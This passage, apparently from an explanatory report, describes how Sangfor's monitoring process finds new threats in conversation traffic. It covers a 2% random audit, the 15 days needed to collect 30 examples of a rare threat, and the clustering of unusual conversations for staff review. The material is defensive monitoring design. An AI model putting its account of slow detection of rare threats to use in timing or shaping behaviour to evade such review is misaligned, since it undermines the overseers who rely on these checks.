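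The 2% random audit should continue throughout because some threats raise no alarm, but it finds them slowly. If a new threat makes up 1% of traffic, reviewers will see two examples a day and need 15 days to collect the 30 that Sangfor's process requires. Sangfor shortens this search by grouping recent conversations whose meaning is far from the training data and sending any group of at least 30 to its staff. For a rare threat, the speed of this search probably matters more than the speed of retraining, which takes a day at most.
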